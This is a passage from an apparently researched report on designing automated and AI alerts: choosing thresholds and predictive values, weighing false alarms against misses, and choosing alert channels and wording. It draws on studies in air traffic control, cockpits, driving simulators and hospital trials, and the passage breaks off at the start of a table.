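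These habits can reverse the ranking of two thresholds. If operators in the earlier example matched their response rate to the PPV and could not check alerts, they would respond to under 1% of real events at the lenient setting (0.95 × 0.009) and about 36% at the strict one (0.80 × 0.44). Real operators would probably answer more than one alert in a hundred at the lenient setting, since people overestimate very low PPVs. Even so, they could easily respond to more real events at the strict setting, although it misses four times as many.

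People do not always ignore useless alerts. The students in Meyer's experiment found non-valid warnings especially hard to ignore when the display integrated the warning with the information they were judging. A useless alert drawn on a scan or video image may therefore do more harm than one in a separate list.

### Whether false alarms do more damage than misses

If false alarms damaged only compliance and misses damaged only reliance, a designer could use the threshold to trade one for the other. With a low threshold, operators would doubt the alerts but could trust the system when it was silent, so they could at least work undisturbed until the next alert. The experiments described at the start suggest that false alarms also damage reliance, which makes the trade worse, though researchers disagree about how much worse.

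Dixon and colleagues found that an aid with many false alarms could be worse than no aid. Students with that aid took 1.69 seconds to report a failure after a true alarm, while students with no aid took 0.91 seconds to spot the same failures. Students whose aid was always right took 0.41 seconds. Students who had the aid with many false alarms were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid. The aid with many misses had no such measurable effect. Its users responded to its few alarms in 0.37 seconds and caught 95% of the failures it missed.

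This evidence suggests that designers should be wary of low thresholds, but Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, published a year later, concludes that they can justify some extra false alarms to avoid misses. Student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. They were helped by an alert that was right about 75% of the time in both experiments. In the first experiment, the alert made ten misses and ten false alarms for every 80 aircraft. In the second, a lower threshold changed this to four misses and sixteen false alarms. The pilots complied less with the alert that had more false alarms, but they detected conflicts more accurately and tracked better.

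The predictive values explain much of the disagreement. Lowering the threshold in the cockpit experiments made alerts slightly less reliable (the PPV fell from 78% to 72%) but made silence more reliable (the NPV rose from 71% to 82%). The aid that did so much damage in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues had a PPV of 56% and sounded on 72 of 80 trials. Half the trials contained a failure, so an alarm raised the chance of one only from 50% to 56%, which gave students little reason to respond quickly.

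Nearly all these experiments used events far more common than the fires, intruders or cardiac arrests that real alerts are meant to detect. A PPV of 56% would mean something quite different for a one-in-10,000 event, because the alert would raise its estimated probability thousands of times over. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people adjust to the PPV than evidence about which PPV is too low.

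Researchers also haven't settled why false alarms make people trust a system less when it is silent. Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people come to see the whole system as unreliable. But in a study by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, students searching for a 3 got a cue and feedback on every trial, so false alarms were no easier to notice than misses. False alarms still reduced reliance.

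The other explanation is that people are more afraid of missing something than of responding needlessly, so any doubt about a system makes them check when it gives no alert. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested this idea with 72 students and the same kind of digit search. This time, students could give up two points to look again before giving an answer worth ten points either way. Half of them believed they were using an alarm system for cancer screening, and the other half believed they were using an aid to sort two types of tissue.

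Students whose aid made many false alarms often looked again after both kinds of cue with the cancer story, but much less often with the tissue story. The story made little difference to students whose aid made mostly misses or equal numbers of both errors. Students also looked again more often when the cue signalled no target, even if both cues were equally accurate. These results support fear of misses as the explanation, although the experimenters advised caution because some rechecking rates did not fit their predictions. If this explanation is right, designers are most inclined to choose a low threshold where a miss would be worst, but that is also where it saves operators the least attention.

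### False conflict alerts in air traffic control

Students in a laboratory rely almost entirely on the alarm, but air traffic controllers also watch the aircraft. Their software raises a *conflict alert* when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed the radar tracks around 495 such alerts, expecting to find a cry-wolf effect. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%.

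Controllers at centres with more false alerts also left more alerts unanswered. But the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), counted 497 alerts from five facilities and found no increase in losses of separation between aircraft either. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert went off.

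The study is good evidence that false alarms don't always lead operators to neglect alerts. A controller who has already spotted a conflict can treat the alert as confirmation, and one who sees two aircraft turning apart can dismiss it at a glance. In both cases the check takes almost no effort, so its cost in the model is near zero. The study covers a narrower range than the laboratory work, because even at the highest false-alert rate, the PPV was 42%. It cannot show how controllers would behave if nearly every alert were false.

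*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from eleven months of high-altitude traffic in West Africa and judged 313 to be false. We would most expect a cry-wolf effect when nearly all alerts are false, but two true alerts are far too few to show whether these controllers had become slower to respond to them.

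Other field figures are hard to use because they conflate the quality of an alert with the response to it. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at American en route centres were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on how many alerts controllers responded to and when. If a controller's lack of response helps to classify an alert as a nuisance, the same data cannot show whether controllers are neglecting valid alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* also found that controllers did not respond to most safety alerts, but many of these alerts were very brief.

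Evidence from elsewhere does point to neglect. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites hospital studies in which false alarms slowed responses to real events, and a report in which computer-security teams called 83% of their alerts false. Security analysts learn to ignore whole classes of alert that are usually caused by harmless local activity. This is a cruder version of what Ana did with the track crew, and it fails when an attack looks like that activity.

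### AI alerts in hospitals

Recent hospital studies report the share of AI alerts that are correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV) more often than they report how staff respond to the alerts. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that predicts when children in intensive care are about to deteriorate critically. The researchers ran it on live patient data but did not show its alerts to staff. It flagged eight of ten cardiac arrests and detected almost twice as many deteriorations as the unit's existing warning tool, but only 4% of its alerts were correct.

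The PPV was 11% to 12% when measured per admission instead of per alert. Both measures are valid, but a nurse who answers each alert separately would experience the lower, per-alert PPV. The model produced 0.21 alerts per patient per day, or about four a day in a 20-bed unit. At that rate, the unit would get a correct alert roughly every six days, after some two dozen false ones.

The study argues that designers should consider the number of alerts over time and not just the PPV, although it accepts that a PPV of 4% may be too low for an alert that fully interrupts work. Considering the number of alerts seems reasonable if a nurse can check on the child in a few seconds. At a stricter threshold, the model caught 61% of deteriorating patients, while the existing tool caught 39% with the same number of alerts. The study concludes that the model can find more of these patients without increasing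 alert fatigue, but no one on the ward saw the model's alerts, so the study could not measure fatigue or neglect.

An alert with a low PPV can still be useful. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* uses the word "worthless" for PPVs of up to 21%, found when a model was tested on past patients. But sepsis can kill within hours, so if one alert in five is a real case, a quick blood test or a second look may well be worth the trouble. The same alert would be a bad reason to start treatment without checking the patient first. The paper is more convincing when it warns against adding predictive alerts to a noisy ward without defining what staff should do about them.

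MedGuard is a machine-learning system that alerts doctors to possible mismatches between a patient's diagnoses and prescriptions. According to *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, it flagged 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, or about 10,000, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. The study contrasts this with older rule-based systems, whose users overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. However, doctors still rejected about 43% of MedGuard's alerts, just below that range, and the study had no comparison group using another system.

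Acceptance is also an ambiguous measure. A doctor could accept an alert by correcting the prescription or by adding a missing diagnosis to the record. Some doctors may have added the diagnosis after thinking about the patient, and others because it was the quickest way to clear the alert. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would need to know how often doctors accepted alerts that were wrong.

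### Choosing a threshold when people adapt to it

A stricter threshold can raise PPV and make operators less likely to neglect alerts, but it can also lead them to treat alerts as triggers, so the remaining false alerts may pass unchecked. Suppose a lenient threshold gives a team 1,000 alerts, half of them true. The team checks every alert, recognises all the true ones and catches 95% of the false ones, so it acts on 25 false alerts. A stricter threshold then leaves 450 true alerts and 24 false ones, a PPV of about 95%. Because the alerts are now nearly always right, the team stops checking them and acts on all 24 false ones.

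The threshold has removed 476 false alerts, but the team makes almost as many needless responses as before, and 50 real events no longer produce an alert. The team has gained the time it used to spend on 1,000 checks. The trade-off may be worthwhile if that time goes to other patients or tasks, but it is not the gain in accuracy that one might infer from the new PPV.

People may still do some checking. In Skitka's study, students followed 65% of the wrong directives from an aid that was usually right. At that rate, the team would act on about 16 of the 24 false alerts. It would still be a mistake to assume that each alert has passed both the model and a careful human check.

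Probably no intermediate PPV makes people weigh each alert. At such values, laboratory participants gave some fast and some slow responses, or answered only a share of the alarms, and neither pattern requires thought about the particular case. The threshold controls how much reason people have to check an alert, but whether they can and do check depends on the rest of the design. Alerts can also show several levels of certainty, so that the designer doesn't have to divide all cases with a single threshold.

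The right threshold depends on what operators are meant to do with the alert. A low positive predictive value (PPV) is tolerable if they are meant to check alerts and alerts are few, but a designer who wants them to act at once should assume they will act on nearly all the false alerts too.

Some designers also add other ways to catch the cases a model misses. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* describes an emergency-department model that flags patients who may have an opioid addiction, so that staff can screen them for a treatment trial. The team had few people to review alerts and chose a threshold that favoured PPV over catching every patient. Simple rules catch some of the patients the model misses, such as those who received naloxone, an overdose antidote, before reaching the hospital. Staff can then take the model's alerts seriously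 without treating the absence of an alert as proof that a patient has no addiction.

A higher PPV can also be hard to reach. To match the busy depot's PPV at the quiet depot without changing the hit rate, the owner would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45%. A stricter threshold alone would make the model miss more intruders. An owner whose guards can check alerts against a second camera and a list of night crews might reasonably leave the threshold where it is.

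## Choosing sound, sight, touch or interruption

When a score crosses the threshold, the depot's model could alert the guard with a tone, a spoken message, a vibrating pager, an icon beside the camera's name, or a window that covers the screen until someone clicks. For the same detection, the choice of channel affects how likely the guard is to notice the alert, how soon, and what they have to stop doing.

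### What each channel does to attention

A tone reaches a guard facing the wrong way, and a vibration reaches one wearing a pager in a noisy engine shed. Both interrupt whatever the guard is doing, even if that task matters more than the alert. They also carry little information, so the guard would know that something had happened but not at which fence. A guard on the phone might have forgotten the tone by the end of the call.

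A visual signal can show what was detected and where, and it can stay on the screen until the guard is ready. It suits alerts that can wait, but a guard who is out on rounds won't see it.

Speech can give detail to people whose eyes are busy, but it takes time. At about 150 words a minute, "Person at the north fence, moving towards the fuel store" lasts four seconds, and the listener can't skip ahead. Speech also competes with other speech, such as a controller's voice in a cockpit. The collision-avoidance system TCAS uses only short phrases like "climb, climb".

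A touch alert can come through the control the operator has to use. Many airliners warn of an approaching stall by shaking the control column, which the pilot has to push. Cars have fewer options. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) chose speech for their experiments because visual messages often disrupt the driver's other tasks, and vibration needs special seats that few vehicles have.

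Designers often combine channels for urgent alerts. US rules for airliners require warnings and cautions to reach the crew through at least two senses, so a pilot looking out of the window still hears the alert. A combined signal also seems more urgent, which is a reason to reserve it for urgent alerts.

### Noticing an alert and obeying it

All these arguments are about whether operators notice alerts. A channel that makes operators notice more alerts will also make them act on more alerts, including false ones, even if they judge each one just as carefully.

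Let *n* be the share of alerts that people notice. Of those they notice, suppose they act on a share *t* of the true ones and a share *f* of the false ones. If true and false alerts are equally noticeable, then:

$$\text{response to true alerts} = n\,t \qquad \text{response to false alerts} = n\,f$$

At the quiet depot, the model produced 90 true alerts and 495 false ones. Suppose guards notice 30% of silent icons and 95% of loud tones, and that with either signal they send a car to 80% of the true alerts they notice and 40% of the false ones.

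| | Silent icon | Loud tone |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols sent to real intruders | 22 | 68 |
| Needless patrols | 59 | 188 |
| Share of patrols that are needless | 73% | 73% |

The tone more than triples the needless patrols, although the guards are no more obedient. A researcher who counted only responses might conclude that people trust tones more than icons. To find out whether the tone changed the guards' judgement, the researcher would need to include false alerts and divide the response rate for false alerts by the rate for true ones. This cancels *n* and leaves *f*/*t*, which is close to 1 for people who treat alerts as triggers.

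A loud alarm could plausibly also raise *f*, by making a check feel like a waste of time, but an experiment that measures only how fast people respond to true alerts cannot detect this. The evidence that placement matters within a single channel is better, because Meyer's experiment used integrated and separate warnings that were both visual.

### Drivers with seconds to decide

When an automated car reaches its limits, it issues a *takeover request*, a signal that the driver must take control. Research on these requests has focused on how quickly and smoothly drivers take over. Zhang and colleagues argue that this research has neglected the decision drivers make first, including whether to follow the car's suggestion.

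They put drivers in a simulator with an automated car that made suggestions about choosing a route, overtaking or avoiding a collision. To judge the drivers' decisions, they first asked 315 people to rate, on a 21-point scale, what they would gain or lose from each combination of suggestion and response. If the car's suggestions are right with probability *p*, the value of a response is, in simplified form:

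$$p\,G_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{wrong}}$$

*G* is the perceived gain from that response, which depends on whether the suggestion is right or wrong. The best response has the highest value, and the researchers measured how far drivers fell short of it.

Suppose a driver values obeying a correct instruction to brake at +8 and ignoring it at −10. The driver values obeying a wrong instruction at −2 and ignoring it at +1. If the car is right 80% of the time, obeying is worth 6.0 on average and ignoring is worth −7.8. Obeying is the better choice unless the car is right less than about 14% of the time.

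In two experiments with 54 people each, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers with more than 3.5 seconds to respond made choices close to the best available value. With less time, they tended to make simple, cautious choices, such as avoiding a collision whatever the car suggested. The alert made them respond, but its content hardly affected what they did, so they were not really weighing the suggestion or obeying it. That may be reasonable when a collision is much worse than a needless swerve, but then a detailed suggestion is wasted. A driver with so little time would also be unable to hear all of a four-second spoken message before having to act.

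The suggestions were spoken, so these experiments cannot show whether drivers would have followed more wrong suggestions if alerted by a tone or a vibrating seat. The team also tested spoken alarms with eight people. The alarms became more urgent as drivers' decisions got further from the best choice. Drivers made better decisions, but with somewhat more mental effort. A follow-up with four people added visual cues. These groups were too small to establish which channel is better, let alone which leads people to follow more wrong suggestions.

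### A drug alert that nearly blocked the order

When hospitals set up alerts in electronic patient records, they mostly choose how much to interrupt staff. A passive alert is an icon or score that staff can ignore. An interruptive alert is a window they must deal with before carrying on, and a hard stop blocks the action altogether. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that pop-up windows are the most common alerts in real deployments of prediction models. Hospitals can also put high-risk patients on a ranked worklist or page a response team.

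The best-known trial of a near-hard stop began in August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians still prescribed both. Brian Strom and colleagues published the results in 2010, and Strom and Schinnar describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011).

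The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to the usual phone calls or to a pop-up that blocked the order. The pop-up described the combination as "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past it by calling the pharmacy, or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second option only seven times.

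The researchers defined the desired response as not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57% of the 194 alerts in the pop-up group. In the control group, the software logged 148 occasions when an alert would have appeared, and clinicians did not reorder on 13.5% of them. The pop-up group's reordering rate was therefore about half the control group's, at 43% compared with 87%. Strom and Schinnar report an 88% reduction, but that figure is for the statistically adjusted odds of reordering, not the probability. The alert worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective, though the two groups still differed at the end.

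The ethics board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was fair. After about six months, the board ended the trial because four patients in the alert group had gone without treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient who needed it to prevent infection did not get it. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

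At the control group's rate, clinicians in the alert group would have withheld the order after about 26 alerts instead of 111. The pop-up therefore led to about 85 extra withheld orders, some for the same patients, and four delays. Whether the extra withheld orders justified the delays depends on how many patients would otherwise have bled, which the trial was not designed to measure.

The four delays are unusually direct evidence that a forceful alert can make clinicians comply when they shouldn't, but they do not show that the clinicians believed the alert. Some may have agreed that the order was a mistake, while others may have meant to phone the pharmacy and been called away. Both count as success under the ten-minute measure. A block can produce compliance without persuading anyone, because the order does not go through if the clinician does nothing.

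Requiring only a response to the alert seems much less effective than requiring a call to a pharmacist. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert that required a response for another risky combination, warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. The alert did no better than a commercial passive one. Responding takes less effort than calling, which may explain the difference, although the drugs and comparison groups also differed.

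Some designs go further than a block by acting automatically and letting the clinician reverse the action. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* includes a mock-up alert telling the clinician that the system has already ordered a different intravenous fluid, which they must cancel if they disagree. If the clinician were called away before responding, the new order would stand, whereas the block at the Philadelphia hospitals would have left the patient with no order.

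### A pop-up about failing kidneys

In a later trial, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested an ordinary interruptive alert and measured patient outcomes. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that affects about 15% of hospital patients, and staff often miss it because it has no symptoms of its own. The trial included 6,030 adults with the condition at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island between March 2018 and December 2019.

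A simple rule based on blood tests identified the patients, and the software randomly assigned each one to an alert or to usual care. In the alert group, a window appeared whenever someone authorized to order treatment opened the patient's record. If that person agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, they didn't see the window again for 48 hours, but their colleagues still did. The window included an option to add the condition to the patient's problem list and a link to a set of low-risk tests.

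Staff noticed the alerts and changed some of what they did:

| | Usual care | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded the kidney injury | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| Ordered an intravenous fluid drip within a day | 34.8% | 38.4% |
| Ordered a urine test within a day | 14.9% | 17.0% |
| Consulted a kidney specialist within 14 days | 23.9% | 23.8% |
| Patient's injury worsened, or patient needed dialysis or died, within 14 days | 20.9% | 21.3% |

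The alert was wrong for only 11 of the 6,030 patients, because of laboratory errors. But getting a doctor's attention helps little if the doctor has nothing useful to do next. No standard treatment reverses kidney injury, and the alert did not recommend anything specific to the patient.

The results were worse at the two non-teaching hospitals, where 15.6% of patients died in the alert group (59 deaths) and 8.6% in the usual-care group (33 deaths). A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The death rate in the two years before the trial had also been 8.6%, which suggests that the usual-care group's rate was not unusually low. However, the researchers chose to compare teaching with non-teaching hospitals only after seeing that results varied between sites. Adjusting for differences between patients reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58. At the four teaching hospitals,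 slightly fewer patients died in the alert group.

Wilson and colleagues looked for a cause of the deaths but did not find one. Extra fluids did not explain them, and neither did the number of other alerts or the type of staff alerted. They suggested that the alerts might have distracted staff from more important care, or pushed them to act when no action was needed, perhaps from fear of being blamed later. In the second case, staff would be treating an accurate alert as a trigger for action, but the trial has no direct evidence that this happened. The researchers had not asked patients for consent, partly because everyone assumed that an informational alert carried minimal risk.

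Later evidence is a little more favourable. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with lower mortality, but they were associated with a lower risk of the injury getting worse, more frequent consultations with kidney specialists, and greater use of dialysis.

### Passive and interruptive AI alerts

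Neither of those trials compared a pop-up with a passive version of the same alert. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, using a statistical model that estimates a patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. The trial ran for six months from August 2022 in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, and the clinics did not routinely screen every patient.

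The model estimated a suicide risk of 2% or more in 596 of 7,732 visits. In about half of those visits, chosen at random, the clinician got both a pop-up and an icon, which was a note in a side panel reading "elevated suicide risk score". In the rest, the clinician got only the icon. Hovering over it opened the same window as the pop-up, so both groups had access to the same information.

Clinicians decided to assess the patient in 42% of visits with the pop-up (121 of 289) and 4% of visits with the passive alert (12 of 307). But many who clicked to say they would assess the patient left no record of doing so. They documented an assessment in 22% of visits with the pop-up (63) and 4% with the passive alert (11). A year earlier, with no alert, the rate for comparable patients in the same clinics was 8%, so the passive alert was no improvement. The true assessment rate with the pop-up may be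 closer to 22% than 42%, because some clinicians may have clicked whatever closed the window, though others may have assessed patients without documenting it.

The trial shows that interruption makes people respond, but not whether they respond to the right patients. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients within a month. Walsh and colleagues found no record of any attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group. Screening could hardly have prevented them all, since clinicians assessed so few patients in the passive group. Either the model overestimated the risk in these clinics or the records missed cases treated elsewhere.

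Automatic compliance may not be a serious problem for this alert, because the pop-up called for a conversation, which is itself a check. A clinician who automatically screens every flagged patient spends a few minutes on each and risks some awkwardness. The same habit would be far more dangerous with an alert that recommended a drug.

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a study of junior doctors in Australia, warns that doctors may fall into the same habit with AI alerts. The study did not test this, because its participants had used only older, rule-based alerts. Walsh, Long and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism*, set out a trial that will at least count how many patients develop blood clots after a model recommends preventive treatment.

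Passive alerts have also had mixed results with patients whose condition is getting worse. *Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* (2025) describes a 30-bed unit that displayed an AI model's warnings as coloured icons, partly to avoid alert fatigue. Charge nurses were supposed to go to the bedside when an icon appeared, but they acknowledged the alert in only 18.6% of cases. Patients were treated no sooner than in the 111 days before the icons were introduced, and most nurses said they would have preferred pop-ups.

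A pop-up might not have fixed this system. Staff typically acted several hours ahead of the alert, both before and after the unit introduced the icons. The model often flagged patients whose decline staff had already recognised, so interrupting them would only have drawn more attention to what they already knew.

Passive displays can work when they add information the team may not otherwise have. CONCERN, a system described in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, detects when nurses start checking on a patient more often and turns that pattern into an hourly risk score for the whole team. Doctors can then see signs of a worry that nurses may not yet have put into words. In a randomised trial covering 60,893 hospital encounters, patients whose teams had the scores were 35.6% less likely to die than those receiving usual care, and their stays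 were 11.2% shorter.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) also reports a benefit. At an academic hospital, the risk that a patient would need a rapid response team or intensive care, or have a cardiac arrest, was 10.4 percentage points lower with an intervention built around an AI model. These systems differed in their models, staff and procedures as well as in how they presented the alert, so their results don't show whether passive displays or pop-ups work better.

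### When operators have other information

Nuclear control rooms are a harder test of whether presentation matters, because the operators are professionals surrounded by instruments. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) reports an experiment in a full-scale simulator at Halden, Norway. Six crews, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator, worked through sixteen disturbances using eight versions of the alarm system.

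The alarms appeared as tiles in fixed positions, as a mix of tiles and a message list, or within the diagrams the operators used to run the plant. The researchers also varied how many redundant and nuisance alarms the system removed, and whether it hid less important alarms or moved them to a separate screen. The filtering removed up to about 75% of the alarms.

Every crew detected the disturbances and dealt with them effectively. The versions made little difference to how well the crews ran the plant, how well they understood its state or how hard they had to work. Any differences mostly depended on how complex the disturbance was. The operators clearly preferred as much filtering as possible, and they liked tiles because important alarms were always in the same place.

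The researchers concluded that no flaw in the experiment had hidden larger effects. In their view, all the versions were well designed, the control room provided plenty of other information, and operators changed how they gathered it to suit each version. This explanation is plausible, but six crews is a small sample, and a badly designed alarm system might have done more damage. All the versions also used the same senses, so the experiment can't show whether a tone works better than a light.

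Claims about alert channels call for caution. Making an alert more noticeable has a large effect when people have little else to go on, as in many laboratory tasks. But a control-room operator who misses an alarm may see the pressure falling on another display. Air traffic controllers also have other information to go on, as did the nurses whose colleagues had acted hours before the icon appeared.

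An alert matters more when people have no other reason to suspect a problem. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a randomised trial in which an AI system read the heart tracings of 15,965 patients. Doctors in the alert group were warned about patients at high risk, while doctors in the control group got no alert. Among the high-risk patients, 0.2% died of heart-related causes in the alert group and 2.4% in the control group. The trial shows the value of the information, but it didn't test whether the way the alert was delivered made a difference.

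The evidence on prescribing alerts is broader but often weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only two of its 13 randomised trials concealed which group the next participant would join. Of 56 before-and-after studies, only 12 accounted for seasonal changes. If a hospital introduces a pop-up in spring and sees fewer problems by summer, the change of season may explain the drop.

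### Matching the channel to the time available

Hospital staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted an alert to interrupt them only as much as the danger justified, taking into account what else they were doing. Those who received alerts cared whether the alerts improved treatment. Administrators tended to count an alert as successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to a safety incident, a standard an alert can meet even if everyone closes it unread.

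How forceful an alert is should depend on more than urgency. A hard stop suits an action that is nearly always wrong and can safely wait. If some patients need the blocked drug at once, the override has to be quick, and someone should follow up on orders that clinicians abandon. A pop-up is better for prompting a short check that people would otherwise forget. Passive displays suit information that staff will look for anyway, but somebody has to be responsible for looking.

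In the table below, "Tested" means that an experiment or trial measured how people responded to that kind of alert in a roughly similar situation. The other cells are inferences from how each channel works.

| Channel | Seconds to respond | During the current task | Later in the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone or vibration | Suitable, with a short visual message | Suitable if people leave the screen | Interrupts for no good reason |
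| Speech | A few words at most. Tested: with under 3.5 seconds, drivers made cautious choices whatever the suggestion | Suitable if people's eyes are busy | Poor, because it leaves no record |
| Passive icon or score | Poor as the only signal | Tested: clinicians chose to screen in 4% of visits | Tested: mixed results for deteriorating patients |
| Pop-up | Suitable only for people already at the screen | Tested: clinicians chose to screen in 42% of visits; no overall benefit in the kidney-injury trial | Poor, because people may dismiss it and forget |
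| Hard stop | Suitable only if acting is worse than waiting | Tested: halved reordering of a risky drug, but delayed treatment for four patients | Rarely relevant, as there is no action to block |

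## Choosing what the alert says

The depot's message, "Person at north fence", names a condition. The owner could instead have the model send a probability, "Intruder at north fence, 70% likely", or a command, "Send a patrol to the north fence". A guard who reads about a condition still has to judge whether it is real, how much it matters and what to do. A probability helps with the first judgement. A command replaces all three and may hide what the model detected. If Ana received a command, she could still open the second camera, but she wouldn't know whether to look for a person, a fire or a broken gate.

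The collision-avoidance system TCAS uses two of these forms: "traffic, traffic" names a condition, while "climb, climb" is a command.

### Naming the problem or the response

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. Either can make the aircraft stall, but pilots usually recover from a wing stall by pushing the nose down and from a tailplane stall by pulling back. They can't see the tailplane from the cockpit, so they have good reason to want an aid that detects ice.

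Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two versions of such an aid with 27 commercial pilots. Nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, nine had a command display that recommended a response, and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with wing ice, eight with tailplane ice and four with none. The aid was right 70% of the time.

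Both displays helped pilots when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the harm was greatest with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, give the stall rates as 30% with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. These figures combine the two displays, so they don't show how much of the harm came from commands. But they do allow a rough estimate of the aid's overall effect:

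$$0.70 \times 18\% + 0.30 \times 89\% \approx 39\%$$

On that estimate, pilots would have stalled less often with no aid. At the same stall rates, the aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to do as well with it as without it.

The status display evidently misled pilots too. "Tailplane ice" was the system's diagnosis, though it sounded like a plain fact, and pilots had little time or evidence to question it. Once they accepted it, they responded as they had been trained to. An alert that names a condition can serve as advice only if the operator can find out whether the condition is real.

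Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The later paper, which Sarter co-wrote, however, suggests that commands may be better for problems that need an immediate response, such as a stall, and status displays where there is more time or where a wrong action would be very serious. This fits the cost model, but it doesn't settle which is better in the case the pilots faced, where they had little time and a wrong action could be disastrous.

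*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review focused on healthcare, lists ways to reduce automation bias, including giving information instead of recommendations and updating the confidence levels attached to a system's output.

Withholding the recommendation can, however, make operators' choices slower and less accurate. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The system recommended a vehicle for half the missions and was right 82.5% of the time. Students chose correctly on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without one. With a recommendation, they also chose about a second faster, but were slightly worse at noticing when the system's supporting information contained an error (93% against 94%). Extra information about the system's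 calculations improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it.

Students who received recommendations did better than either the system alone or unaided students, which suggests that they weighed the advice instead of simply obeying it. They had up to a minute per mission and a screen showing everything they needed to work out the answer themselves, while the pilots had neither. Whether operators treat a recommendation as a trigger seems to depend at least as much on whether they have a chance to check it as on how it is phrased.

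### Alerts with several levels

A *likelihood alert* has several levels that show how probable the event is. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz.

An ordinary alarm has one threshold, with a green light below it and a red light above it. The simplest likelihood alert keeps that threshold and adds a second, higher one. Cases between the two produce a yellow warning, and only cases above the higher threshold produce a red alarm. The system flags the same cases as before, but red alarms are now more likely to be true than the old ones were, and yellow warnings are less likely to be.

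Operators can then spend their time on the alerts that need attention. False warnings may also damage trust less, because a message that a value is "potentially too high" isn't clearly wrong if the value turns out to be normal.

In an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, which the 2014 comparison summarises, participants answered about 70% of a two-level system's alarms, 43% of which were true. With three levels, they answered 99% of the red alarms, 88% of which were true, and 31% of the yellow warnings, 29% of which were true. They ignored more alerts in total with three levels, but most of the alerts they ignored were false.

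Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk then compared versions of an alert system with two, three and four levels. In the chemical-plant task from the section on thresholds, 44 students ordered chemicals and repaired containers without being able to check the alerts. Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty. Every version flagged 68 containers, of which about 29 were faulty. The first three rows below show how many alerts the students answered. The other rows are estimated from those responses and the share of alerts at each level that were true.

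| | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
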